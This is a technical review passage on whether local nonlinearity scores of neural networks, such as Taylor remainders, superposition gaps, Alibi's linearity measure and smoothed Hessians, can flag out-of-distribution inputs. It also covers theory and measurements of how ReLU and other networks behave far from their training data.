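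Torop and colleagues blur the network's output with a Gaussian and take the Hessian of the blurred function. Averaging the original function's Hessian over many nearby points doesn't help, because that Hessian is zero at nearly all of them. They prove that the blurred function's Hessian equals the average of Σ⁻¹δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ, where δ is a random Gaussian step with covariance Σ. This works because the gradient changes systematically with the step when the function bends. For ReLU(x − 1) at 0.9, the blurred curvature is 0.00007 when the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.02, 2.4 when it is 0.1 and 0.78 when it is 0.5. The choice of radius therefore matters as much here as for the gap.

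Another remedy replaces each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, and leaves the weights unchanged. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) takes this approach. Softplus smooths each hidden unit separately, so the effect on the output depends on the layers between that unit and the output. Torop and colleagues compared the two remedies on a toy network trained to compute Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, Gaussian blurring gave an interaction of about 2.5, the average of the four values, at all but the smallest radii. Softplus gave that value only over a narrow range of smoothing. A monitor that scores the softplus version also measures a slightly different network from the one in use.

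### Alibi's linearity measure

Seldon's *LinearityMeasure* documents a ready-made version of the superposition gap in Alibi, an open-source library for explaining machine learning models. The score is

L = ‖Σ αᵢf(vᵢ) − f(Σ αᵢvᵢ)‖,

so higher values mean less linear. Alibi offers two ways to combine N sampled points. The global version averages all of them at once, with weights of 1/N. Here "global" means the whole neighbourhood of x, not the whole data distribution as in the global residual. The pairwise version compares x with one sampled point at a time, using the midpoint between them, and then averages the N gaps:

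L = (1/N) Σ ‖½f(x) + ½f(vᵢ) − f(½x + ½vᵢ)‖.

These versions can give very different numbers for the same points. For ReLU(x − 1) at 0.9 with sampled points 0.4 and 1.4, the global version gives 0.2, the same as the symmetric gap. The pairwise version gives 0 for 0.9 and 0.4, and 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.4, so its average is 0.025. For a smooth output, a pairwise gap is about δᵀHδ/8, a quarter of the symmetric gap for the same step, because the midpoint is half a step from either end.

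The global and pairwise versions also treat signs differently. The global version sums the signed gaps before taking the norm, so positive and negative curvature can cancel. For x₁² − x₂² at the origin, with one point sampled in each direction along each axis, the global score is 0. The pairwise version takes the norm of each gap first and gives r²/4.

Seldon's *alibi.confidence.model_linearity* reference page lists different defaults for the library's two entry points. The `LinearityMeasure` class uses the pairwise version, whereas the `linearity_measure` function uses the global one. Someone who sets a threshold with one and then deploys the other would get false or missed alarms caused by the different defaults rather than the inputs.

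Both use the "grid" sampling scheme by default, with 10 samples, a region size of 0.04 and a resolution of 100. With these settings, the code in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.model_linearity* divides each feature's range in the training data into 100 steps. For each sample, it moves every feature up or down by one, two, three or four steps at random, except features that never varied in training, which have a range of zero and stay fixed. It doesn't clip the results, so about half of the black pixels it moves in an image would take slightly negative values, which no real image contains.

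The alternative, "knn", uses the K training examples nearest to x as the sampled points. For classifiers, both schemes compute the gap on the logarithms of the output probabilities, with 10⁻¹⁰ added to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. For regression models, they use the outputs directly.

### What the documentation demonstrates

Alibi's *Linearity measure applied to fashion MNIST* tests a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The first demonstration treats each layer in turn as the output and averages the global score over 100 images, with 20 samples per image. The text calls these training images, but the code takes them from the test set. The first convolution scores 0 because convolutions are linear. The ReLU that follows raises the score, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value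 in each small patch, raises it further.

The second convolution and the later dense layers also change the score, even though they are affine and add no nonlinearity of their own. If the gap before such a layer is the vector g and the layer's matrix is W, the gap after it is Wg, so the score changes only because W stretches or shrinks the gap. Layers also differ in size, from 50,176 outputs after the first convolution to 10 at the end, and a norm over more outputs tends to be larger. The bar heights in the layer chart therefore don't reliably show where the network is most nonlinear.

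The second demonstration scores the test images of each class and plots the class averages and distributions. Large differences between classes would be a problem for a monitor with a single threshold, because images from the least linear classes would cause most of the false alarms. An operator could set a separate threshold for each predicted class, but the monitor would then apply the wrong threshold to misclassified images.

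Neither demonstration includes an OOD test. All the scored images come from Fashion-MNIST, and the documentation includes no check of whether high scores go with errors. Alibi's *Linearity measure applied to Iris* comes a little closer by scoring five iris classifiers on a grid of sepal lengths and widths that extends one centimetre beyond the training data on each side. But it reports only score maps and summary figures for the whole grid, without comparing points inside and outside the training range. Alibi therefore provides a usable score but no evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs.

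### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, a ReLU network scores zero on nearly every input. With so many ties, AUROC would be close to 50% even if the network bends very differently around unfamiliar inputs. If the radius is too large, the test includes parts of the input space that have little to do with x.

The distance from x to the nearest crease gives a lower limit for the test radius. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) considers the largest ball around x in which no unit switches on or off. The ball's radius is the smallest distance from x to any unit's switching boundary. For a unit whose input is z, that distance is |z|/‖∇z‖, which gives 0.1 in the running example. An exact calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit, so an operator might do it for a sample of training inputs and choose a test radius well above the typical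 value.

A low score at one radius does not guarantee a low score at another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem that makes this precise. If a simple approximation is accurate in one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any approximation of the same kind can achieve over the whole input space. For affine approximations, d is zero only if the network is affine.

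The practical remedy is to score ordinary held-out inputs at several radii, then either fix one radius before deployment or keep the scores at all of them. Choosing the radius that best separates a particular set of out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones would make the detector look better than it would be on new kinds of input.

### Directions, samples and dimension

Alibi's default settings give a larger radius when the input has more features. A step moves each feature by about 2.7% of its range (root mean square), so its length grows with the square root of the number of features. The typical step is 0.04 long with two features that each range from 0 to 1, and 0.77 long with the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image. Torop and colleagues correct for this by dividing the intended radius by √d, where d is the number of features, to get the standard deviation for each feature.

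High dimension also makes it hard to find the directions in which the function bends. Suppose a smooth function of 784 features curves along only one direction. A random step has on average 1/784 of its squared length in that direction, so the average gap is 784 times smaller than the gap for a step of the same length along it. More samples make the average more precise but not larger. With N samples, the relative error of the average is about √(2/N), or 45% for 10 samples and 10% for 200. A monitor that draws new random steps on each run would also give the same input different scores. Reusing one fixed set of steps for every input removes that variation.

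Real classifiers may resemble this example. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) studied the boundary between predicted classes for two CIFAR-10 networks. Near ordinary images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Directions computed from 100 training images were also unusually curved near held-out images. A monitor could therefore store a few such directions and test only those. But these results describe the boundary near ordinary images, so the logits might bend in other directions, particularly around unfamiliar inputs.

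Another approach looks for the worst step instead of the average one, as some adversarial training methods do. Random sampling is a weak way to find the worst step. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a sampled estimate of the largest remainder with a mathematical upper bound for a small synthetic transformer. Even after being multiplied by 1.5 for safety, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the bound in all six settings. A sampled maximum can never exceed a valid upper bound, however poor the sampling, so this result does not validate the estimate, although the paper presents it that way. The true worst case could lie anywhere between the sampled maximum and the bound. The bound would make a poor alarm because it relies on a limit on the network's slope that holds for all inputs.

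### Norms and output scale

A linearity score depends on how the step and the gap are measured. Alibi's documentation describes the size of the grid region as an L1 distance, the sum of the changes in all features, but the code limits each feature separately. Scaling each feature by its range prevents a feature recorded in millimetres from counting a thousand times more than it would in metres. But this scaling ignores correlations, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as neighbouring pixels that change in opposite directions. Drawing Gaussian steps with a covariance proportional to that of the training data keeps the steps more realistic, though it tests only directions in which the training data vary.

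Alibi takes the Euclidean norm of the deviation from linearity over all classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, small deviations in hundreds of irrelevant logits can outweigh a larger one in the logit that determines the prediction. To anticipate wrong answers, it may be better to test the linearity of the difference between the top two logits.

Multiplying a network's output by 10 also multiplies every gap by 10, although the function is no less linear in any useful sense. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, address this with a normalised curvature,

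C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where f is the training loss, ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction and ε is a small constant. For a small step, the Taylor remainder divided by the slope is at most about ½C(x)‖δ‖². They found that this measure was stable between training and test samples, while the unnormalised curvature was not. That is encouraging for false alarms, since a threshold set on training inputs would otherwise not carry over to new inputs of the same kind.

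Dividing by the slope fails where the slope is close to zero. For ReLU(x − 1) at 0.9 the slope is exactly zero, so the relative remainder is infinite at radius 0.5, and adding ε makes the score depend mostly on the value of ε. One alternative uses the output changes on either side of x. Let a = f(x + δ) − f(x) and b = f(x) − f(x − δ). The ratio

|a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

is twice the size of the symmetric gap divided by the total change. It always lies between 0 and 1, and rescaling the output leaves it unchanged. It is 1 for the ReLU example at radius 0.5, and 0.05 for eˣ at 0 with a step of 0.1. If all three outputs are equal the ratio is undefined, and a monitor can set it to zero.

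*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a version of infidelity that multiplies the predicted changes by whichever constant fits best. This would correct the tangent of x + 0.01 sin(100x), which is twice too steep, but the remaining error would still be in the output's units.

### Log-probabilities bend where logits do not

Alibi uses log-probabilities because it may have access only to a classifier's final outputs. For logits zⱼ and softmax probabilities pⱼ,

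log pⱼ = zⱼ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The last term is the same for every class but varies with the input. Alibi's documentation treats it as an unknown constant C(v), ignores it, and warns that the score may differ from one computed on the logits. The term adds nonlinearity that the logits don't have.

With two classes whose logits differ by sx, the curvature of each log-probability has size s²p(1 − p). This is s²/4 when the classes are equally likely and about s²/100 when one has a probability of 99%. The score is therefore high where the classifier is undecided, and it also increases with the square of the slope. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, give the general formula for ReLU classifiers. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class,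 is

W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. All of this curvature comes from softmax. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, uses the same property to compute second derivatives of the probabilities from the first derivatives of the logits alone. A monitor based on such curvature could succeed merely because it responds to uncertainty and slope, so a fair test should include both as baselines.

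Logistic regression has exactly linear logits, but Alibi gives it a maximum score of 0.018 in the Iris demonstration. The neural network's maximum is only 0.116, so the artefact isn't negligible by comparison.

Using the logits, if they are available, solves this problem. Otherwise, one can subtract the average log-probability over all classes from each log-probability. This cancels the unknown term and leaves each logit minus the average logit, so logistic regression scores zero.

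This doesn't remove the effect of the added 10⁻¹⁰, which stops log-probabilities from falling below about −23. In the Iris demonstration, a random forest reaches a maximum of 12.07, by far the highest of the five models. A forest can give a class a probability of exactly zero, and if that probability then rises to 1%, its log-probability jumps from −23 to around −4.6. Much of the forest's score probably comes from the choice of 10⁻¹⁰. Very confident neural networks can reach the same lower limit.

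### Nearest neighbours avoid the unfamiliar region

According to Alibi's documentation, knn sampling excludes out-of-distribution inputs from the calculation because every sampled point comes from the training set. This is reasonable for describing a model on realistic data, but it makes the score less useful for monitoring. In the global version, the code runs the network at the K neighbours and at their average, but never at x. Two inputs with the same neighbours therefore get the same score, even if one is an ordinary image and the other lies far outside the data.

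The pairwise version runs the network at x and at the midpoints between x and its neighbours. When x is unfamiliar, its neighbours are far away, so the score reflects distance from the training data as well as the network's curvature. For a function with constant curvature, the score grows with the square of that distance. It might detect unfamiliar inputs well, but nearest-neighbour distance might do equally well without running the network.

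The choice of directions may also affect the result. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 directions, shared across inputs, in which the class boundary curves most. For one of their networks, random noise had about 6% of its squared length in these directions, while the difference between two randomly chosen images had only 1%. A test that steps from one image towards another may therefore miss much of the bending that random steps would reveal.

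A monitor can avoid these problems by sampling around x at a fixed radius. The grid scheme does this if the operator corrects the radius for dimension. Comparing the measured bending with the distance from x to the nearest training example would show whether bending adds any information beyond that distance.

### Cost in forward passes

A forward pass runs the network once, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient, takes a similar amount of compute. The compute needed for N steps or sampled points is as follows.

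| Test | Passes | With N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor remainder of one output | N + 1 forward, 1 backward | 11 forward, 1 backward |
| Symmetric gap | 2N + 1 forward | 21 forward |
| Alibi, pairwise | 2N + 1 forward | 21 forward |
| Alibi, global | N + 1 forward | 11 forward |
| Torop and colleagues' smoothed Hessian | N forward, N backward | 10 forward, 10 backward |

The Taylor remainder, the symmetric gap and Alibi's pairwise version each use the forward pass at x that the prediction already needs. Alibi's global version and the smoothed Hessian use only passes at other points. The smoothed Hessian also has d² entries, about 10¹⁰ for a typical ImageNet photograph. The symmetric gap estimates δᵀHδ for a chosen step without building that matrix.

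The points to test don't depend on the network's outputs, so a computer with enough memory can process them all in one batch. In the Fashion-MNIST demonstration, which used a network with 822,410 parameters, scoring the 10,000 test images with 21 passes each took 32 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per image. For a much larger network that already uses most of the available hardware, 21 passes would take roughly 21 times the computation per input. An operator could reduce this by testing only a few fixed directions, or only the layers after a chosen point in the network.

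The knn scheme adds a search through the training set. Alibi's code rebuilds its search index for every input it scores, then looks up the same input once per training example and keeps only the first result. Building the index once and searching it once per input would give the same neighbours much faster.

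## What theory predicts away from the training data

A ReLU network provably becomes exactly affine very far from the training data, so a local test of distance from linearity returns zero for the most unfamiliar inputs.

### Every ray ends in one linear region

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, because N hidden units allow at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to work out what happens along a ray, the inputs αx obtained by multiplying an input x by larger and larger numbers α.

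The inputs that share a pattern satisfy N linear inequalities, one per unit, so they form a convex region. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves it can never return. There are finitely many regions, so the ray is eventually in one that it never leaves. The argument uses only the regions' convexity, so it also holds for rays that start at the centre of the training data instead of the origin.

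A local test also involves steps off the ray. For almost every direction x, the distance from αx to the boundaries of the last region grows in proportion to α, so a ball of any fixed radius around αx eventually fits inside the region. The Taylor remainder and the superposition gap are then exactly zero. The argument gives no upper bound on how large α must be for this to happen.

### Confidence far from the data

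Hein and colleagues use the last region to show that a ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its training data. In that region the logit of class k is αvₖᵀx + aₖ, where vₖ is the class's row of the region's matrix. Let c be the class with the largest vₖᵀx. Its lead over any other class l is

α(v_c − v_l)ᵀx + a_c − a_l,

which grows without limit as α increases. The softmax probability of c is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), summed over the other classes, so it approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which makes the winning class unique for almost every x. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.

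They also tested the prediction by scaling up random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the factor for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, cannot help, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit.

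Other remedies change the model. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible weights, are less overconfident far from the training data, but the problem can persist. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combined classifier becomes less confident away from the data. The second network is also a ReLU network, so it also becomes linear far from the data.

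Scoring log-probabilities instead of logits doesn't restore the signal, because the curvature that softmax adds shrinks exponentially as the top logit's lead over the others grows. Similarly, *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, widely used uncertainty scores of ReLU classifiers converge to a fixed level on OOD inputs. On synthetic data, the gradient of the predictive entropy also shrank with distance from the training data, so changes to the input had less effect on the entropy.

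### How soon the network becomes linear

The last region could begin too far from the training data to matter to a monitor, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, study how quickly a trained network becomes linear. Their Theorem 1 covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, which gives an explicit formula for the trained function. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many regions, so the argument about a last region doesn't apply.

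The theorem states that, for any direction v and any step h > 0,

(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h → β_v as t → ∞,

where β_v is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε, so the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

The rate depends on how many units still switch far out. A unit with weights w and bias b switches where t·wᵀv + b = 0, which happens at large t only if w is nearly perpendicular to v. If the weights and biases are standard normal, 3.2% of units switch beyond t = 10 and 0.32% beyond t = 100.

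Theorem 1 concerns steps along the ray, where the gap falls at least as fast as 1/t³. The gap for sideways steps falls more slowly. In this setting the bias acts as an extra input fixed at 1, and scaling every input, including that one, scales the output by the same factor. Curvature across the ray therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, so at a fixed radius, doubling the distance roughly halves the gap for sideways steps.

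Xu and colleagues tested finite ReLU networks with two or four layers by training them on simple nonlinear functions of one, two or eight variables, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded the output at regular steps from the edge of the training range out to ten times that range. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix that more than 96% of the values were above 0.99.

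This supports the claim that networks become nearly linear a short distance outside the training data, but the test is lenient. Between 1 and 11, a straight-line fit has an R² of about 0.96 even for x², and 0.99 for two joined line segments where the second is half again as steep as the first. The test could therefore miss some bending just outside the training range, where a monitor would receive mildly unfamiliar inputs.

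### The local score reverses

A small network shows what this does to the two kinds of score. Let

f(x) = x + 2max(0, x − 1) + 2max(0, x − 2) + 2max(0, x − 3).

(ReLU units can produce the first term as max(0, x) − max(0, −x).) This function equals x² at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and joins those points with straight lines. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the best affine fit is 4x − 2.5, with an R² of 0.94 and an RMS residual of 1.19. The table compares the symmetric gap at radius 1 with the global residual.

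| Input x | Network output | x² | Local gap | Global residual | Multiple of RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 12.5 | 12.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 30 | 36 | 0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 58 | 100 | 0 | 20.5 | 17 |
| 100 | 688 | 10,000 | 0 | 290.5 | 244 |
| −10 | −10 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 | 27 |

The local gap is 1 in the middle of the training range, falls towards the edges and is zero everywhere outside. If a large gap is taken to mean an unfamiliar input, AUROC would be 0%, the worst possible value. A larger radius r only moves the problem further out, because the gap is still zero for every x above 3 + r.

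Reversing the rule, so that a low score raises the alarm, would work perfectly here. But many networks also have straight stretches within the training range, where the reversed rule would raise false alarms. It would also miss unfamiliar inputs that lie near a crease. An operator would need to know in advance how far the unfamiliar inputs will be from the training data.

The global residual keeps growing because the network and the fitted map continue along different lines. If A_out is the matrix of the last region, the residual along a ray is α(A_out − A)x plus a constant, so it grows unless the two maps have the same slope in that direction. In the example, it exceeds 2.5 exactly when x is outside the training range, and a check on distance from the mean would flag the same inputs.

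Neither score shows whether the output is correct. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model extrapolates correctly only if it represents the rule that generated the data, not just a fitted approximation to it. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it extrapolates with essentially zero error if the training data include the bend at x = 0. It cannot represent x² exactly, and the example network is wrong by 42 at x = 10. Far from the data, the local gap is zero for both functions. If the training data are spread evenly around zero, the best affine fit to |x| is flat, so the global residual would flag correct outputs.

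Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear targets. If the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. Both scores are then zero, which is the right value if the aim is to anticipate errors.

### Other activations and normalisation

Many current networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width converges to a linear map along each direction, and proves a companion theorem for tanh, which levels off at both ends. The proofs depend only on how the activation behaves for very large inputs, so they also apply to smooth relatives of ReLU such as Swish.

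GELU, a common activation in transformers, multiplies its input z by the standard normal distribution function Φ(z). It is nearly linear for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. A GELU network with one input can grow without limit on both sides, because hidden units with positive input weights are nearly linear on the far right and those with negative weights are nearly linear on the far left. Rocha and colleagues found this growth in a network with 64 GELU units trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its 34 units with positive input weights determined the slope on the far right, which was 5.50, and its 30 units with negative weights determined the slope on the far left, which was −5.93. At 200 and −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, whereas x² is 40,000.

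In repeats with widths from 4 to 128 and three random seeds each, the output grew on both sides in 14 of 15 networks. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output flattened on the left. GELU is thus an exception to the guess based on a single unit, but it still loses the local signal, because sloping and flat lines are both affine. The signal disappears quickly. The second derivative of GELU is φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density, and at z = 5 it is only about −0.00003.

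A sigmoid network in the same study levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The best affine fit to x² on the training range is the constant 3, with an RMS residual of about 2.7. The global residual therefore stops growing at six to eight times its usual size. That could still trigger an alarm, but the score no longer shows how far the input is from the training data.

Layer normalisation also flattens the output. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so far along a ray, doubling the input roughly doubles the values before normalisation but barely changes them afterwards. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's expected output bounded for all inputs. In the paper's experiments, small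 ReLU networks without the layer continued the local trend in a straight line outside the training range, while those with it soon levelled off.

### Bending near the origin

*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) describes a case in which the network is nonlinear around an unfamiliar input. Kim uses the same kind of infinitely wide, two-layer ReLU network as Xu and colleagues, but moves the entire training set very far from the origin in one direction and keeps the test input near the origin. The network is then quadratic around the test input, although its second derivative can be zero in some directions.

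The origin is special because, with random weights and biases of similar size, most units switch near it. With a single training point, one can work out the function by hand. Let the point be at distance t with label gt, and let s be the position on the line from the origin towards it. As t grows, the trained function tends to

f(s) = (g/2π)(1 + πs + 2s·arctan s).

The function's slope is close to g on the side of the training point, g/2 at the origin and close to zero on the far side, much like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its curvature is 2g/(π(1 + s²)²), which is 0.64g at the origin, 0.16g at s = 1 and 0.006g at s = 3. The function is therefore nearly quadratic at the origin and nearly straight a short distance away. Under Kim's theorem, all derivatives above the second vanish at the origin, but this function's fourth derivative does not.

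This could happen with a temperature sensor that normally reads around 300 kelvin and returns 0 when it fails. A high local score would then correctly indicate an unfamiliar input. Centring the inputs before training, which is standard practice, moves the data to the origin and removes the effect.

### Reversion to a constant

With images and text, which have many more input dimensions than these examples, networks often respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with three loss functions. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions generally moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, such as the average label under squared error or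 the class frequencies in classification. The exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the internal features. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rotated or noisy images produced features that were less aligned with the directions in the weight matrices. The features shrank from layer to layer, until the biases largely determined the output. They also gave theoretical support for this shrinkage in simplified ReLU networks.

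A constant function is affine, so a network that has fully reverted to a constant has a local gap of zero. But outputs can be close to constant and still bend, as 0.01 sin(100x) does. Kang and colleagues measured outputs, not gaps, so their results make a small local gap plausible but don't establish it.

The features of unfamiliar inputs may even move towards a region where the later layers bend more. After a ReLU, all features are zero or positive, so those of familiar inputs lie to one side of the origin, while those of unfamiliar inputs shrink towards the origin. This resembles Kim's setting, but the shrinkage alone does not show whether the later layers bend more near the origin.

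Under squared error, the constant the network reverts to is the average label, which is normally close to the network's average output on the training data. The affine fit also passes through that average, so once the network has reverted, the global residual is about −A(x − E[x]). Its size depends only on how far the input moves the affine map's output from its average. If the input moves it as far as a typical training input does, the residual is √(R²/(1 − R²)) times its usual RMS value, a factor of 4.4 when R² is 0.95 but only 1 when R² is 0.5. An unfamiliar input that barely moves the affine map's output would have a small residual and would not be flagged.

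### When inputs are bounded

The theorems about rays assume that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Most of their scaled noise images went outside that range. When they clipped the values to the range, the networks without special training still gave over 98% of the images a confidence above 95%. The theorem doesn't imply this result, because clipping moves an image off the ray. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, clipping would also set about 88% of the pixel values to 1.

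Within the valid brightness range, the same networks behaved more as Kang and colleagues describe. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 83% confidence on smoothed noise images and 95% on ordinary test images. The other three networks were also less confident on noise. Confidence can therefore fall as images become unfamiliar and rise again only at brightness levels that no image file can contain. Rocha and colleagues also see no conflict between the two findings, and limit their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation.

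Kang and colleagues' theory assumes input vectors of length at most 1, so it covers only bounded inputs. Language models' inputs are bounded in a different way, because they are sequences from a fixed vocabulary and a word can't be scaled up by a factor of ten.

The far limit matters more for measurements with no fixed maximum. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on nine physical and chemical features of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. Networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, while a standard network reached 0.31 and made more extreme predictions. A global residual might flag these extreme predictions, but a local test could miss them if the network had already become linear.

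For images, the theorems do not determine whether local nonlinearity rises or falls between the training data and the limits of the pixel range. A network can have many creases there, and only measurements on trained networks can show where they are.

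## Measured bending near training points and along adversarial directions

The simplest way to measure where a trained network bends is to count its linear regions. Two studies compared these counts for familiar and unfamiliar images and got opposite results.

### Region counts near the data

*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) bounds the number of linear regions inside a sphere around an input. Its algorithm calculates, layer by layer, how far each unit's input could move while the network's input stays inside the sphere. A unit whose input cannot reach zero cannot switch on or off there. If C units might switch, the sphere meets at most 2^C regions, so if C is zero, the sphere lies within a single region.

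In one experiment, small networks learned to tell the digits 0 and 4 apart in MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. The bound was computed at a radius of 0.4 around 1,000 training digits, 1,000 test digits and two sets of 1,000 random images. One random set kept each pixel within its range in the training data, and the other used the full greyscale range. The spheres around training digits tended to contain more regions than those around arbitrary points.

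This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, but brightness may explain it as well as familiarity does. Digit images are mostly black, so random images are generally brighter and further from the origin. Inputs further from the origin tend to be further from a unit's switching boundary, so a sphere of fixed radius would reach fewer boundaries around any bright image. A fairer test would use unfamiliar images as dark as the digits, such as letters. An average of these bounds can also depend on very few inputs. If C is 0 for 99 inputs and 20 for one, the average bound exceeds 10,000.

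Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the region counts around all four kinds of image fell for several epochs and then rose. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* cites experiments in which the counts near the training data instead fell late in training. A threshold on region counts would therefore depend on when training stopped.

Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, found a significantly lower density of linear regions along paths of realistic faces than along straight lines between the same images. They trained a ReLU network on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, and used an image generator to make pairs of new faces. For each pair, the realistic path ran through about 100 generated faces that gradually turned the first face into the second. The middle of the straight line was a blend of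 the two faces rather than a plausible face.

The network in this experiment had learned random labels, and a classifier trained on real labels might place its creases differently. The two paths also differ in both direction and location. Stepping in the same directions from a realistic face and from a blend would separate these two effects.

Both results may be right, because noise and blended faces are unfamiliar in different ways. But an alarm based on one result would have the wrong sign for the other kind of input.

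### Many regions can be nearly alike

A count treats every region as equally nonlinear. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, object that neighbouring regions of a large network may compute almost the same affine function. They propose a measure called absolute deviation. For two inputs x₀ and x₁, let a be the straight-line interpolation between the outputs f(x₀) and f(x₁). The absolute deviation of one output is

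D = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

taken along the segment from x₀ to x₁. It is the area between the network's output and the straight line that joins its endpoints. Alibi's pairwise score compares the same two functions, but only at the midpoint.

For a function with a single crease, where the slope changes by s at distance t along a segment of length L, the deviation D is |s|t(L − t)/2. A slope change of 1 in the middle of a segment of length 2 gives two regions and a deviation of 0.5. Nine evenly spaced creases on the same segment, each raising the slope by 0.01, give five times as many regions but a deviation of only 0.033, about one-fifteenth as large.

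Gamba and colleagues measured region density and absolute deviation in two kinds of convolutional network, VGG8 and ResNet18. They took 1,024 training images, shifted each one around a small circle, and joined the shifted copies into a closed path. Across paths, the rank correlation between the two quantities ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, so region density was only weakly related to how much the network bent along a path.

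Replacing some CIFAR-10 training labels at random forces a network to fit a more irregular function. With 20% random labels, absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on essentially every path, for both ResNet18 and VGG8. Region density was higher on 95% of paths for ResNet18 but on almost none for VGG8.

The difference also appeared across ResNet18 networks of different sizes trained with 20% of the labels random. As network size increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at the size where the network first fitted every training label, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Absolute deviation was low for the smallest networks, peaked at the same size as test error and then declined. Region density increased steadily with network size. The largest networks therefore had the most creases but bent less than medium-sized ones.

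Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tiwari and Konidaris measured how sharp the creases were, so their counts do not show whether bending is greater near the data. Gamba and colleagues' measure could show this, but they applied it only around training images. Like other unnormalised gaps, the measure also grows with the scale of the output, so steeper slopes may explain part of the increase with random labels.

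### How far the tangent holds before and after training

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from an MNIST digit before the tangent approximation fails. It tests the output of the second of the network's two hidden layers. At each of 50 images, it takes 100 directions from a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, which ranks directions by how strongly that layer responds to them. It then finds the largest step α at which the true output and the tangent's prediction still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

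Before training, α was between about 0.2 and 0.4 in all directions. After 49 epochs, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive. Training appears to have made the network more linear around ordinary digits, mainly in directions to which it barely responds.

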